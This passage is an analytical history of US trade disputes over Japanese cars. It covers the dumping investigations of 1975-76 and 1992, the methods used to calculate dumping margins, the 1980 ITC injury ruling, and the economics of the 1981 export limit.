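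Unlike a company engaged in predatory pricing, the exporter gains from higher volume straight away and need never raise its prices later. The difference matters because predatory pricing is rarely profitable. In a study for Congress, *How the GATT Affects U.S. Antidumping and Countervailing-Duty Policy*, Arnold (1994) observed that a Japanese company that drove every American producer out of business would still face German ones when it tried to raise its prices. Arnold also argued that a country normally gains from dumped imports, because its buyers save more than its producers lose. That calculation covers sales at today's prices, but Howell's argument is about where companies will invest over many years, so it needs a separate answer.

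Howell's main example is British steel before the First World War. Britain let steel in freely, while Germany and the United States had high tariffs, and their cartels and trusts kept prices up at home. Charles Schwab, the president of U.S. Steel, testified in 1901 that manufacturers exported even at a loss to run their works "full and steady". A British steelmaker told an inquiry in 1904 that at full capacity he could sell his extra output for 10 percent less than his current cost and still double his profit. Such witnesses stood to gain from a tariff, and Howell accepts that dumping was not the main cause of Britain's industrial decline.

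The argument applies to an industry only under certain conditions:

- **A closed home market.** Greg Mastel, a supporter of dumping law whom Lindsey (1999), in *The U.S. Antidumping Law*, quotes, explained that in an open one, traders would ship the cheap exports back and pull down the home price.
- **Weak competition at home.** A tariff keeps out foreigners, but domestic companies can still undercut one another until the high profits disappear.
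- **High fixed costs.** Otherwise a full factory has little cost advantage over a half-empty one.
- **Persistence.** The cheap exports have to last long enough to change where companies invest.
- **No superior efficiency.** An exporter that is better than its rivals would beat them in an open market too.

Carmaking has high fixed costs, but the condition about efficiency makes this argument hard to use against Japan. King and Vaughn themselves say that Japanese production was the most efficient in the world by the 1970s. A defender could reply that earlier protection had created that efficiency. Even so, a duty based on what a car cost in 1980 would be a poor remedy for how Japan treated its industry in the 1960s.

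American investigators can find dumping without showing that the exporter's home market is closed. Lindsey reviewed 141 company-specific findings from investigations that began in 1995 or later. Of the 107 that found dumping, only 2 relied wholly on a straightforward comparison of American and home-market prices, the one method that could point to a protected home market. Moore (2015), in *Sanctuary markets and antidumping*, studied American manufacturers that faced dumping cases abroad between 1994 and 2007 and found little evidence that they had a protected market at home. That result does not carry over to Japanese carmakers, whose home market was a long-standing grievance in Detroit. In *Basic Concepts and Principles of the Trade Remedy Rules*, a 2002 submission to the World Trade Organization, the United States defends dumping duties as a response to protected home markets but concedes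 that duties alone will not fix those markets.

### The questions in dispute

- Did Japanese companies sell cars in the United States for less than they charged at home, or for less than the cars cost to make?
- Did high profits in a closed Japanese market pay for cheap exports?
- How much of Detroit's slump came from imports, and how much from recession, fuel prices and its own choice of models?
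- How much did the export limit cost buyers, and how did Detroit, its workers and the Japanese companies share the money?
- Which Japanese factories would have opened in the United States without the limit, and how much later?
- Did Detroit use the years of protection to close the gap in cost and quality?
- In industries where governments did impose dumping duties, did the protected companies recover?

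## Were Japanese cars dumped?

American officials investigated the pricing of Japanese vehicles in 1975–76 and again in 1991–92. Both cases found some dumping but ended without duties. How much the findings prove depends on how officials calculated the dumping margin, because the methods of the time could produce a margin even for a company that charged the same price in Japan and the United States, or that made a profit on every car.

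### How investigators calculated the margin

The formula itself is simple:

dumping margin = (fair value − export price) ÷ export price

Both prices have to be in the same currency, so the margin depends on the exchange rate. Suppose a Japanese company sells a car for 1,200,000 yen at home and $5,000 in America. When a dollar buys 240 yen, the home price is worth $5,000 and the margin is zero. If the dollar falls to 200 yen and the company changes neither price, the home price is worth $6,000 and the margin is $1,000 ÷ $5,000, or 20 percent. Inflation can have a similar effect. Peter Ehrenhaft, the Treasury official then in charge of tariff affairs, complained of "almost daily movement in dumping margins" when prices rose faster in America than in the exporting country (Ehrenhaft (1979), in *An Administrator's Look at Antidumping Duty Laws in United States Trade Policy*).

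A weak yen makes dumping harder to show because it lowers the dollar value of a car's price in Japan. But in 1982 the UAW said that a weak yen gave Japanese cars an unfair advantage.

The result also depends on how investigators treat export sales above fair value. Suppose fair value is $5,000, and the exporter sells one car in America for $4,500 and another for $5,500. The average export price is $5,000, so a comparison of averages finds no dumping. If investigators instead compare each sale with fair value and ignore the $500 by which the second car exceeds it, they count $500 of dumping on $10,000 of sales, a margin of 5 percent. This method can be defended because an average lets an exporter hide low prices in one region behind high prices in another. But it also makes a company appear to be dumping if even one of its sales is below fair value, however high its other prices are.

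The Treasury also had to allow for selling costs, and it did so unevenly. GAO's *U.S. Administration of the Antidumping Act of 1921* (1979), a report by the audit agency of Congress, gives the example of a product that sells for $113 in both countries. The exporter spends $10 a unit on selling it at home and $3 in America, where it sells through its own subsidiary. The Treasury deducted the full $3 from the American price, along with transport and import duties, but it deducted no more than the same $3 in selling costs from the home price. After transport was also deducted from the home price, the product sold for $109 at home and $104 in America, a dumping margin of almost 5 percent. With the full $10 deducted, the home price would have been $102 and there would have been no margin. The rule could matter for Japanese carmakers, which sold many of their cars at home through door-to-door salesmen.

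Before 1975, a company that sold at a loss both at home and in the United States could escape a dumping charge, because its two prices matched. The Trade Act of 1974 closed this gap by requiring the Treasury to disregard home sales below cost if they were substantial, went on for an extended period and would not recover all costs within a reasonable time. Leaving out these sales raised the average home price. If too few sales remained, the Treasury calculated a "constructed value" by adding at least 10 percent for overheads to the exporter's cost of materials and manufacture, and then at least 8 percent of the new total for profit.

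For a car that costs $4,000 in materials and manufacture, the minimums are $400 for overheads and $352 for profit, which makes a fair value of $4,752. A company that had actual overheads of $400 and accepted a 3 percent profit would charge $4,532. Investigators would find a dumping margin of almost 5 percent, even though the company made money on the car. GAO recommended in 1979 that Congress drop the two minimums and use each company's own overheads and profit. Congress kept them until a 1994 world trade agreement required their removal.

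| | 1975–76 | 1991–92 | After the 1994 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who calculated the margin | Treasury | Commerce Department | Commerce Department |
| Prices compared | Average home price with each export sale | Average home price with each export sale | Usually average with average |
| Lasting home sales below cost | Left out | Left out | Left out, under stricter conditions |
| Minimums in constructed value | 10% overheads, 8% profit | 10% overheads, 8% profit | None |

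The 1970s entries come from GAO and the later ones from Arnold's study for Congress. When the Treasury collected duties, it used another method, comparing each shipment's price with the home price at the time of purchase or export. The margin could then shrink a great deal. For Mexican sulphur, it was 73 percent during the investigation, but the Customs Service later calculated 3.5 percent. Exporters may also have changed their prices in the meantime. Neither vehicle case got as far as collecting duties, so their margins were never recalculated this way.

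### The complaint of 1975

On 8 July 1975 John Dent, a congressman from Pennsylvania, complained to the Treasury that foreign companies were dumping cars in America. The UAW filed its own complaint three days later. In August the Treasury opened eight investigations, one each for Belgium, Britain, Canada, France, Italy, Japan, Sweden and West Germany. (Nelson counts seven countries.) Nearly every imported car came from these eight countries, including the many that Detroit's companies built in Canada.

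The Treasury doubted from the start that the imports had injured the American industry. Under a rule that took effect that year, it could send such a case to the ITC for a 30-day screening. The ITC held a hearing on 19 August and ruled on 8 September. Five of its six commissioners explained their votes in four opinions, which appear in the U.S. International Trade Commission's *New, On-the-Highway, Four-Wheeled, Passenger Automobiles* (1975).

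Under the law, the question for the ITC was whether there was "no reasonable indication" of injury. A yes would have ended the inquiry. The majority announced that it "does not determine that there is no reasonable indication" of injury. The commissioners had declined to stop the Treasury's inquiry, but they had not found injury. Will Leonard, the chairman, pointed out that the inquiry would have continued even if they had done nothing. They did not find dumping either. Italo Ablondi wrote that at this stage "we must assume" that sales below fair value had taken place, and ask only about injury.

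The Treasury had given the ITC the alleged dumping margins as wide ranges. Their upper limits ran from 20 percent for Canada to 73 percent for West Germany, and the ITC published no separate figure for Japan. Two members of the majority, Catherine Bedell and Joseph Parker, called this information "highly imprecise and uncertain" but still counted the high upper limits as a reason to continue the investigation.

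Their other reasons were the slump in Detroit and the growth of imports. American factories sold about a quarter fewer cars in 1974 than in 1973, and their sales fell by nearly another fifth in the first half of 1975. The eight countries' share of retail sales rose from 15 percent in 1968 to 25 percent in 1974 and 30 percent in early 1975. These shares are much higher than the usual import figures for the period because they include cars from Canada. The share rose in early 1975 mostly because sales of American cars fell. About a third fewer foreign cars arrived in the first half of that year than a year earlier, but importers kept their sales steady by selling from stock.

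Leonard's opinion relied on the law's low standard, which required dumped imports to be a cause of the industry's injury, but not the main cause or even a substantial one. He listed five possible causes: the energy crisis, Detroit's delay in building economical cars, the recession, environmental standards and the imports. He said he could not measure any of them after a month's work, so he could not rule out the imports.

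Ablondi, who joined the majority only in part, voted to continue the cases against Japan, West Germany and Italy. Japan had 8.5 percent of the American market in 1974, its share was rising, and at least some of its cars sold for less than American ones. He would have dropped the cases against Belgium, Britain, France and Sweden, which each had less than 1 percent of the market, and the case against Canada, because most cars from there were Detroit's own models at Detroit's prices. His evidence against Japan concerned underselling, which is not the same as dumping, since a Japanese car can be cheaper than its American rival simply because it costs less to build.

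The vice chairman, Daniel Minchew, would have ended all eight investigations. Small cars had gone from about 36 percent of the market in 1970–72 to more than 51 percent in early 1975, and American companies had been slow to follow. Minchew thought this shift and the recession were enough to explain both Detroit's slump and the level of imports. He saw no threat of future injury, because the American share of the small-car market had risen from 46 percent in 1970 to 59 percent in 1974. He also objected that the majority was asking importers to prove a negative. Before the government continued such a large inquiry, he wanted direct evidence that dumped cars had done the damage, and he said there was none.

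Minchew was right that the evidence was thin. But Congress had given the ITC just a month and told it to stop a case only if there was no reasonable sign of injury. Five of the six commissioners thought the case on Japan should continue.

### How the Treasury ended the case

European governments warned that the inquiry could endanger the world trade talks then under way, according to Nelson. The Council on Wage and Price Stability, a federal body that monitored inflation, said there was no evidence of dumping and that imports were helping to hold prices down. When the Treasury decided to continue that autumn, importers denied the charge, and The Press' *"Dumping" Study* (1975), a news item from New Zealand, reported that no evidence had yet been found against them. The car cases took up so much of the Customs Service's time that from July 1975 to May 1976 it almost stopped calculating the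 dumping duties owed on other goods.

The Treasury issued a tentative decision in May 1976 and closed all eight cases on 13 August. According to GAO, it closed them because the exporters that had sold below fair value gave "certain specialized commitments". They had also taken steps to "reduce or eliminate" the gap between their American prices and their higher home prices. GAO also mentions "unique circumstances" but does not explain them.

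The Treasury found dumping, and GAO's yearly totals imply that it did so in all eight cases, including Japan's. But GAO does not name the companies that dumped or give their margins, and Nelson reports only that dumping existed in some cases. Neither shows whether Toyota or Nissan was among them, or whether the margin was 2 percent of the price or 30.

The settlement does not establish that the margins were tiny. Ehrenhaft wrote that in the 1970s the Treasury generally accepted promises from exporters only when their margins were minimal, roughly 1 to 1.5 percent, but the car settlement looks like an exception to that policy. GAO attributes several other closed cases to minimal dumped sales or to exporters' promises to end them, and it gives a separate explanation for the cars. An exporter that has promised to "reduce or eliminate" a gap may also still have some of it left.

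Between 1975 and 1977 the Treasury found dumping, or sales below fair value, in about 80 percent of the cases it completed. The harder step was the full injury ruling by the ITC, which the car cases never reached because of the settlement.

The UAW supported the settlement. By then Detroit was recovering, and the value of American manufacturers' shipments rose 38 percent in 1976. The settlement did not necessarily help American producers, because an exporter can close a price gap by charging less at home instead of more in America, and then its American rivals face the same competition as before. Ehrenhaft warned that settlements could hurt buyers by becoming "a convenient cover" for foreign and domestic companies to raise prices together with the government's approval.

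### The minivans of Toyota and Mazda

In 1991 the Big Three filed a dumping complaint against Japanese minivans. All three companies were losing money, and they had never before taken the same side on a trade issue, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Three Lose Round on Minivans*. In the best-known attack on the case, *Miniban* in *The New Republic*, Bovard (1992) says that Commerce Department officials had urged the companies to file it. On 19 May 1992 the department announced dumping margins of 6.75 percent for Toyota and 12.7 percent for Mazda. Duties at those rates would have raised the price of a Toyota minivan by as much as $1,700 and that of a Mazda by as much as $2,700.

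Bovard objected mainly to the 8 percent minimum for profit. By his figures, the average American company made 5 or 6 percent in a good year. He wrote that without the minimum, Toyota would have had no dumping margin and most of Mazda's would have disappeared.

A rough calculation supports him. If the full cost of a minivan, including overheads, is *C*, its fair value is 1.08*C*. A margin of 6.75 percent means that Toyota's export price was 1.08*C* ÷ 1.0675, or about 1.01*C*, which is about 1 percent above cost. Mazda's price was 1.08*C* ÷ 1.127, or about 0.96*C*, which is about 4 percent below cost. This assumes that the department used constructed value throughout and that the margin was the same on every minivan.

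Bovard also disputed how the department calculated costs and prices. Relying largely on Ford engineers, it decided that Toyota was paying some of its related suppliers too little for parts. It included the cost of developing future Toyota minivans in the cost of current ones. In many cases it compared the cost of building a new Mazda with the American price of a used one. It also studied eight months instead of the usual six, and did not adjust for swings in the exchange rate during the Gulf War. In an internal memo, Francis Sailer, a senior Commerce official, acknowledged that the exchange rate alone added 1.9 points to Mazda's margin.

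The department had no power to waive the 8 percent minimum, which was in the statute. It also had reason to check what Toyota paid its suppliers, because a carmaker can make its costs look low by buying cheap parts from a company it partly owns. The comparison of new minivans with used ones is much harder to justify, if Bovard describes it correctly.

According to Arnold, the Commerce Department rejected the dumping accusation in only 3 percent of its cases between 1988 and 1992. A finding against any one industry is therefore weak evidence that it dumped. Arnold thought the department's methods were biased if they were meant to catch unfair pricing, but made more sense if they were meant to protect American companies from troublesome imports in general. The ITC was the bigger obstacle for complainants, since it found no injury in 41 percent of the cases that reached its final ruling in those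 years.

The minivan case failed on 24 June 1992, when the ITC ruled by four votes to two that Japanese minivans had not injured the American industry, even if their prices were unfair. American companies still had 88 percent of the minivan market, and Chrysler alone had 53 percent. The commissioners blamed Detroit's own products for the ground it had lost in the late 1980s. The magazine *Consumer Reports* had advised readers to avoid most Chrysler minivans because of faulty transmissions.

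Clyde Prestowitz, a former trade adviser to the Reagan administration, replied that "you don't have to lose market share to suffer injury". He argued that the damage could be severe if Japanese competition forced Detroit to accept lower profits on minivans while it was losing money on its other cars. The law does count lost profits as injury. Chrysler had also told the ITC that competition from the new Japanese models was a key reason it had started offering rebates, and that its profits had fallen as a result. The company had a lot to lose, since one trade magazine had estimated its gross profit at $5,000 on each minivan.

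But Prestowitz shows only that competition from Japanese minivans could have hurt Chrysler. To blame dumping, one would have to show that Chrysler could have charged more if Toyota had raised its prices by 7 percent and Mazda by 13 percent. That is doubtful, because according to Bovard the Japanese minivans already tended to cost significantly more than American ones.

The minivan market was also less clearly divided between American and Japanese companies than the complaint implied. Chrysler built more than half of its minivans in Canada. Ford owned a quarter of Mazda and was about to sell a minivan it had developed with Nissan.

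The complaint may have helped raise prices even though it led to no duties. By the time of the ruling, the prices of Japanese minivans and other vehicles had risen sharply, and some observers attributed this to the dumping charges and other threats of protection. On the day of the ruling, the House Ways and Means Committee voted to classify imported minivans as trucks, which would have raised their tariff from 2.5 percent to 25 percent, an increase much larger than either dumping margin.

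### The refunded tax

Critics of Japan also charged that it subsidised its exports by not collecting its commodity tax on them. The Supreme Court had already rejected this argument in 1978, in *Zenith Radio Corporation v. United States*. Zenith, an American television maker, had asked the Treasury to put countervailing duties on Japanese electronics because Japan exempted them from the same tax, or refunded it, when they were exported. The Treasury refused, and the Court unanimously upheld the refusal.

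The Treasury had held since 1898 that refunding the sales tax on exports does not subsidise them, as long as the refund is no larger than the tax. The Court found this a reasonable reading of the law. The reasoning is that buyers should be taxed in the country where they live. If Japan taxed its exports, an American buyer could pay both a Japanese sales tax and an American one.

The same reasoning applies to cars. According to the Congressional Research Service, Japan charged the tax on all cars sold in the country, so an American car sold in Tokyo bore it too. Under the *Zenith* ruling, leaving the 15 percent tax, or $600, off a $4,000 car bound for Los Angeles was not a subsidy. If Japan had refunded $700, the extra $100 would have been a subsidy. But the complaint about cars was only that Japan left the tax off exports.

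The refund did not count as dumping either. Investigators added the uncollected tax to the export price before comparing the two prices. In the example, that makes both prices $4,600 and the margin zero. Without this adjustment, every Japanese car sold at the same pre-tax price in both countries would have had a dumping margin of 15 percent.

*Zenith* did not deal with the other complaint about the tax, that its higher rate for big engines discouraged Japanese buyers from choosing American cars. Even if that complaint was justified, it concerned Detroit's exports to Japan, not the price of Japanese cars in America.

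### Price gaps, losses and predation

A company can charge less abroad than at home, which economists call price discrimination, and still profit on every sale. It can also sell below cost without any plan to ruin its competitors, for example because it has too much stock. Neither practice is by itself predatory pricing, and the evidence on Japanese cars differs for each of the three.

In the mid-1970s some exporters charged less in America than at home, and the Treasury's 1976 settlement concerned them. But neither investigation covered 1979 to 1981, when Japan's share of the American market rose fastest and the campaign for limits was at its height. The petitions that the UAW and Ford filed in 1980 did not allege dumping. The weak yen that Detroit complained about would also have narrowed any gap between American and home prices.

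Even a proven gap would not have shown that profits from a closed home market were paying for cheap exports. Ehrenhaft noted that investigators did not usually ask whether a cartel controlled the exporter's home market, and that they could base a margin on monopoly prices. American cars put little pressure on prices in Japan, where only 3,929 were sold in 1981. The Congressional Research Service attributed the low sales mostly to special taxes, inspections, the cost of adapting the cars, poor distribution and the cars' unsuitability for the market. But Japanese carmakers competed with one another at home, and neither case measured how much they earned there.

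The evidence of selling below cost is weaker and comes from the minivan case. By the Commerce Department's own disputed figures, Mazda was losing about 4 percent on each minivan while Toyota roughly broke even. The UAW conceded that Japan had a cost advantage of at least $1,000 a car, which could explain low prices around 1980 without any losses.

Neither case tested for predatory pricing. A 1916 law set severe penalties for it, but complainants rarely used that law because they had to prove the seller's intent, which GAO called a "near impossible requirement". The two vehicle cases relied on later laws that did not require proof of intent. Predation is also unlikely because Toyota, Nissan and Honda were competing with one another for American buyers. If one had taken losses to drive out Chrysler, the others would have gained as much from Chrysler's absence without taking the losses.

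## The 1980 ruling on what had hurt Detroit

The dumping cases were about prices, but the escape-clause petitions that the UAW and Ford filed in 1980 raised the question of how much of Detroit's slump imports had caused. The UAW petitioned the ITC on 12 June for five years of quotas and higher tariffs on imported cars and light trucks. Ford filed on 4 August, seeking quotas on cars and a 25 percent duty on light trucks, according to *Operations of the Trade Agreements Program*, the ITC's yearly account of trade policy (Jennings, Goodman and colleagues, 1982).

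Congress meant the escape clause to give an industry a "breathing space" to become more competitive, according to GAO's *Changes Needed in Administering Relief to Industries Hurt by Overseas Competition*. An industry qualifies only if imports are an important cause of its serious injury and no less important than any other single cause. The injury was clear. All of the Big Three lost money in the first nine months of 1980, which had never happened before, as Commissioner Paula Stern noted in the ITC's published opinions, *International Trade Commission Determination on Lack of Injury to Domestic Industries* (1981). The dispute was over how to rank the causes, which depended on how the commissioners counted them.

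### The advice to President Carter

President Carter met the carmakers and the union in May and asked for a review of the industry. He received the reply, *Memorandum From Secretary of the Treasury Miller to President Carter*, at the start of July. By the third week of June, carmakers had 239,000 workers on indefinite layoff, and Miller estimated that suppliers had laid off another 450,000. The import share had risen from 17.7 percent in 1978 to 28.4 percent in May 1980. Import sales had fallen from an annual rate of 2.8 million cars in the first quarter to 2.1 million in May, but sales of American cars had fallen faster.

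In March Carter had decided to oppose limits on Japanese cars. Detroit was then selling most of its small cars as fast as it could build them, so a limit would have raised prices without creating many jobs. By June some small-car lines stood idle, and Miller thought the case for a limit had improved a little. He thought a limit could plausibly cut imports by at most 250,000 cars in the next year. If every disappointed buyer chose an American car, about 19,000 car workers and 28,000 others would get jobs.

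A cut of 500,000 cars would add $689 to the price of a Japanese car. It would cost buyers between $1.1 billion and $4.7 billion, depending on whether American cars also became more expensive. Miller put this at $25,000 to $100,000 for each job created. By comparison, a car assembler would earn about $19,000 in a full year at $9.25 an hour, the wage Senator John Chafee of Rhode Island cited to the Senate Finance Committee.

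The cost per job depends on how many buyers would switch to American cars. Miller's range implies about 45,000 jobs. His ratios give about twice as many for a cut of 500,000 cars if every buyer who can't get an import buys an American car instead, which would halve the cost per job. He also left out what the government would save on unemployment benefits. Still, the number of jobs was small under any of these assumptions. Nanto and Elwell estimated that holding all car imports to 1.7 million a year, the level the UAW had requested, would create between 9,000 and 49,000 jobs at carmakers and their suppliers in 1981.

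Carter's advisers disagreed about whether he should ask the ITC to hurry, a narrower question than whether to limit imports. Vice President Walter Mondale, the Treasury, the trade representative and the Transportation, Labor and Commerce departments favoured asking. The Council of Economic Advisers, the State Department, the budget office and Alfred Kahn, Carter's inflation adviser, opposed it.

Miller set out the arguments on each side. A request would show Detroit that the President cared, warn Japanese companies not to push their exports, and perhaps discourage Congress from passing quotas of its own. But it would also look like a reversal of Carter's policy and might force a decision on imports before the November election. If the ITC then found no injury, Carter would be "in an awkward spot".

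Carter made the request anyway, and announced it in Detroit on 8 July along with about $1 billion in aid for the industry. He wrote to the ITC's chairman, Bill Alberger, that an investigation of normal length "could cause major uncertainties". According to Jennings and colleagues, the ITC refused to speed up, but the Congressional Research Service reported that the ITC cut about three weeks from the investigation. The ITC voted on 10 November, six days after Carter lost the election and on the date Miller had expected before the request.

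The administration had already raised protection for trucks without a finding of injury. In May the Treasury reclassified imported cab chassis (trucks shipped without a cargo bed), which raised the tariff from 4 to 25 percent on $1.4 billion of imports, most of them from Japan.

### How the commissioners counted causes

Alberger, Stern and the vice chairman, Michael Calhoun, voted against the petitioners, while George Moore and Catherine Bedell voted for them. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, the ITC found that imports were an important cause of the industry's problems but less important than the recession and other factors, and that finding was enough to defeat the petitions.

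Quimbee's *Report to the President on Certain Motor Vehicles and Certain Chassis*, a case summary for law students, lists inflation, unemployment, rising interest rates and higher energy costs as reasons demand for cars had fallen. Imports might outweigh each of these causes taken separately, but they seem minor if the four are treated as a single cause, a general fall in demand. Commissioners in the majority grouped the recession, credit difficulties and the rising cost of owning a car together.

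Calhoun cited six precedents since 1975 in which the ITC had ranked a fall in demand above imports as a cause of injury. But commissioners had not always agreed on how to treat a recession. Stern recalled a 1975 case about plywood door skins in which Daniel Minchew treated the industry's usual downturns as normal and measured any injury against that baseline. His colleagues instead counted the downturn as a possible cause of injury and weighed it against imports. The UAW and Ford would have had a much better chance under Minchew's approach.

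Moore and Bedell found that car imports had increased enough to be a substantial cause of serious injury, or of the threat of it. A good argument for their conclusion is that car sales fall in every recession, so weighing imports against the recession as a whole makes relief hardest to win when a carmaker is weakest. But there is no natural place to stop dividing up a recession, and with enough divisions almost any import becomes the largest cause. In 1988 Congress changed the law in the petitioners' favour by barring the ITC from combining the causes of falling demand in a recession into a single cause.

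The shift from large cars to small ones was harder to classify. Suppose gasoline prices rise and 100 owners of large Chevrolets decide to buy small cars. If 62 choose American models and 38 choose imports, Detroit loses 38 sales. It would have kept those sales if gasoline had stayed cheap or if there had been no imports. Counting the shift and the imports as separate causes means dividing the same 38 sales between them.

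Calhoun examined the shift in buyers' taste in the most detail, while Stern doubted whether it should count as a separate cause. She noted that the ITC had counted such a shift when buyers moved to a product from outside the industry. Earlier rulings suggested that a move between products of the same industry, such as from natural sugar to corn sweeteners, might not count.

This is why the importers argued about how to define the industry. Toyota wanted the ITC to recognise five separate industries, with small and large cars in different ones. Sales of small American cars had been growing, so a small-car industry would have had trouble proving injury, and the makers of large cars had lost their customers to a different product. Calhoun rejected the division because the line between large and small cars was too imprecise.

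Stern also doubted that limits would help Detroit retool, which was the union's main reason for wanting them. Ford had not shown that relief would make it easier to raise money, and the companies' investment plans did not depend on it. The companies could hardly retool faster anyway, because American machine-tool makers had a 16-month backlog of orders. Stern wrote that "imports are not the root problem" and suggested changing the tax rules on depreciation instead.

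### Splitting the lost sales

Part of this dispute is a matter of arithmetic. The number of American cars sold equals the size of the market multiplied by Detroit's share of it, so a fall in sales has two components:

loss from a smaller market = fall in total sales × old domestic share

loss from a lower share = fall in domestic share × new total sales

By Nanto and Elwell's figures, the market shrank by 996,523 cars between the first half of 1979 and the first half of 1980, to about 4.65 million. Detroit's share fell from 78.74 to 73.10 percent. The smaller market therefore accounts for about 785,000 of the lost American car sales, and the lower share for about 262,000.

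| Period | Fall in domestic sales | From a smaller market | From a lower domestic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 to 1979 | 980,000 | 538,000 (55%) | 442,000 (45%) |
| First half of 1979 to first half of 1980 | 1,047,000 | 785,000 (75%) | 262,000 (25%) |
| 1978 to 1980 | 2,740,000 | 1,920,000 (70%) | 820,000 (30%) |

The last row uses the Congressional Research Service's totals for 1980. Measuring the loss of share against the old, larger market would move a few points from one column to the other. The ITC's staff ran a similar calculation, changing total sales and the import share one at a time. Former Treasury official Peter Ehrenhaft, who represented Ford in the case, and his colleague Karen Ward wrote that expert evidence had never been so pivotal in an escape-clause ruling.

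If the fall in demand counts as a single cause, the figures support the majority, with 70 percent for demand and 30 percent for imports. But if the 70 percent is split equally among the recession, more expensive credit and the cost of owning a car, each accounts for about 23 percent, and imports become the largest cause. The result also depends on the years chosen, because imports did much more of the damage in 1979, when their sales grew by 326,000, than in early 1980, when the market collapsed.

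Some American companies suffered more than others. Between the two half-years, Ford and Chrysler together sold 588,000 fewer cars, while Toyota and Nissan sold 106,000 more. General Motors' sales fell roughly in line with the market, which helps explain why Ford petitioned for relief and General Motors did not.

The loss of share can be divided further between the shift to small cars and imports' gains among small-car buyers. Miller told Carter that imports had gained "principally" because small cars were a growing part of the market. Between 1973 and early 1980, small cars rose from 44 to 64 percent of sales and imports from 15.4 to 26.4 percent. If every import counts as a small car, a simplification that Calhoun also used, imports went from 35 to 41 percent of the small-car market. If they had stayed at 35 percent, their share of all sales would have risen to 22.4 percent. The shift to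 small cars therefore explains 7 of the 11 points that imports gained, which supports Miller. But measured from 1976, when imports' share was at a low, the shift explains only about 5 of nearly 12 points.

*A Time-Series Investigation into Factors Influencing U.S. Auto Assembly Employment* (Munger, 1985), a later staff report to the Federal Trade Commission, tried to rank the causes statistically. It used monthly data from 1972 to March 1981 to relate hours worked in car assembly to incomes, pay, the prices of imported cars and gasoline, and other factors. Munger then recalculated employment for the year before the export limit, changing one factor at a time. American assembly plants had about 245,000 production workers that year.

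| Assumption | Additional assembly jobs |
|---|---|
| Personal incomes stay at their mid-1979 level | 55,300 |
| Car workers' pay premium over other factory workers falls to the Japanese level | 41,400 |
| Imported cars become no cheaper after September 1979, allowing for better quality | 27,400 |

Munger concluded that imports played a significant part but not the main one. The recession estimate changes only people's incomes and leaves out interest rates and fuel costs, so it supports the ITC's ruling even if the causes of falling demand are counted separately. But the evidence is weak, because the estimated effects of import prices and pay were not statistically significant. Gasoline prices had the clearest effect, but Munger did not calculate an alternative scenario for them.

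### From a lost case to an export limit

The ruling closed one legal route to limiting Japanese imports. Carter said he had no authority to negotiate a limit with Japan without a finding of injury. Some observers thought the ruling also weakened the position of European carmakers, who flew to Tokyo the following week to ask for similar limits and did not get them.

But the ITC had decided only that the escape clause did not apply. Carter had said he lacked the authority to negotiate a limit, and a House measure to grant it died in the Senate, but the Attorney General's office advised that a President could negotiate one after all. A quota bill from Senators Danforth and Bentsen then kept up the pressure. Senator Chafee objected at the January hearings that Rhode Island factory workers, who earned $5.80 an hour, would pay more for their cars to help people who earned $9.25. On 9 March, Commerce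 Secretary Malcolm Baldrige, trade representative William Brock and Transportation Secretary Drew Lewis, all of the Reagan administration, testified on auto legislation before the Senate Finance Committee.

While the new administration avoided naming a number in public, Japan's trade ministry had its own reasons to settle. It had pleaded with the carmakers to restrain their exports in 1980, and they had not done so. Miller reported that each company feared losing sales to the others, and that all feared lawsuits from their American dealers. No company had to cut back alone under a government ceiling.

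On 1 May 1981, Japan's trade minister announced a limit of 1.68 million cars, a cut of 7.7 percent. According to Jennings and colleagues, the limit would rise in the second year by 16.5 percent of any growth in the American market. If Americans bought a million more cars, Japan could ship 165,000 more.

By Miller's timetable, a victory at the ITC could have led to a negotiated limit by the middle of May 1981. The petitioners lost, but they still got a limit about two weeks earlier. It was looser than they had requested. The UAW had wanted to hold imports from all countries to about 1.7 million cars, while the agreement allowed Japan alone to send almost that many and did not restrict European cars.

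## Who gained and who paid under the 1981 export limit

In 1981 Japan's trade minister said that the limit would end by March 1984 whatever happened, but it lasted until March 1994. The Big Three had recovered by the original deadline, going from a loss of more than $4 billion in 1980 to a profit of $6.3 billion in 1983, but Congress, the UAW and the companies wanted it extended. Atsumi (2017) recounts in *A review of Japanese voluntary export restraint (VER) on automobiles* that when Washington stopped asking for the limit in 1985, Japan kept it to avoid new disputes.

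### The ceilings and how Japan shared them

The ceiling stayed at 1.68 million cars for the first three years, each running from April to March. The agreement had allowed it to grow with the American market in the second year, but the market shrank. The ceiling rose to 1.85 million in 1984 and 2.3 million in 1985, then fell to 1.65 million for the last two years. Pickup trucks did not count toward it, and neither did cars that Japanese companies built in the United States.

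The trade ministry gave each company a quota based on its exports in 1979 and 1980 and checked its shipments every month, according to *U.S. Sales Structure Strengthened amid Voluntary Restraints*, part of Toyota's official history. A company with a popular new model therefore could not simply ship more of it to take sales from a rival.

Japan filled its export allowance almost exactly in most years until March 1987, according to *Voluntary Export Restraints on Automobiles* by Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes (1995, revised 1999), one of the most detailed studies of the limit. Imports fell 5 percent short of the allowance in the following year and 24 percent short in the year from April 1990. By then Japanese companies were building many more cars in America. These figures are from pages of the revised version that Rysman (2009) reproduces in the lecture slides *Structural Econometrics in Industrial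 Organization*.

A full quota does not prove that the limit held sales down. Demand was weak in the early 1980s, when the prime interest rate reached almost 19 percent, and Japanese companies might not have sold many more cars anyway. They also had reasons to ship their full quotas in a slump. They could keep unsold cars in stock for a better year, and a company that shipped less risked a smaller quota later, because the ministry loosely based later quotas on market shares. Roger Smith, the chairman of General Motors, said in May 1981 that losing 140,000 cars from a market of 10 million would have "little immediate impact". Douglas Fraser of the UAW also thought the ceiling was too high to matter much. But neither man was neutral, and there were many reports of buyers struggling to find basic Japanese models. Toyota recalls a constant shortage of cars.

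### How a limit on numbers raises prices

Suppose Americans would buy 1.98 million Japanese cars a year at $5,000 each, but Japan ships only 1.68 million. At $5,000 there are 300,000 more buyers than cars. Dealers stop offering discounts, and makers can charge more and still sell every car. The price rises until 300,000 people have bought something else or kept their old car. If that takes an increase of $1,000, the remaining buyers pay an extra $1.68 billion.

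The cars cost no more to build, so the whole $1.68 billion is quota rent. Japanese makers collect it if they raise their wholesale prices, but any markup their American dealers add goes to the dealers and stays in the United States. A tariff that raised the price by the same $1,000 would reduce sales just as much, but the $1.68 billion would go to the US Treasury.

The 300,000 people who drop out also lose. Someone who would have paid up to $5,600 for the car misses a bargain worth $600. These losses range from almost nothing to $1,000. If they average $500, they total $150 million. Economists call this a deadweight loss because nobody else gains what these people lose.

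| | Export limit | Tariff of $1,000 |
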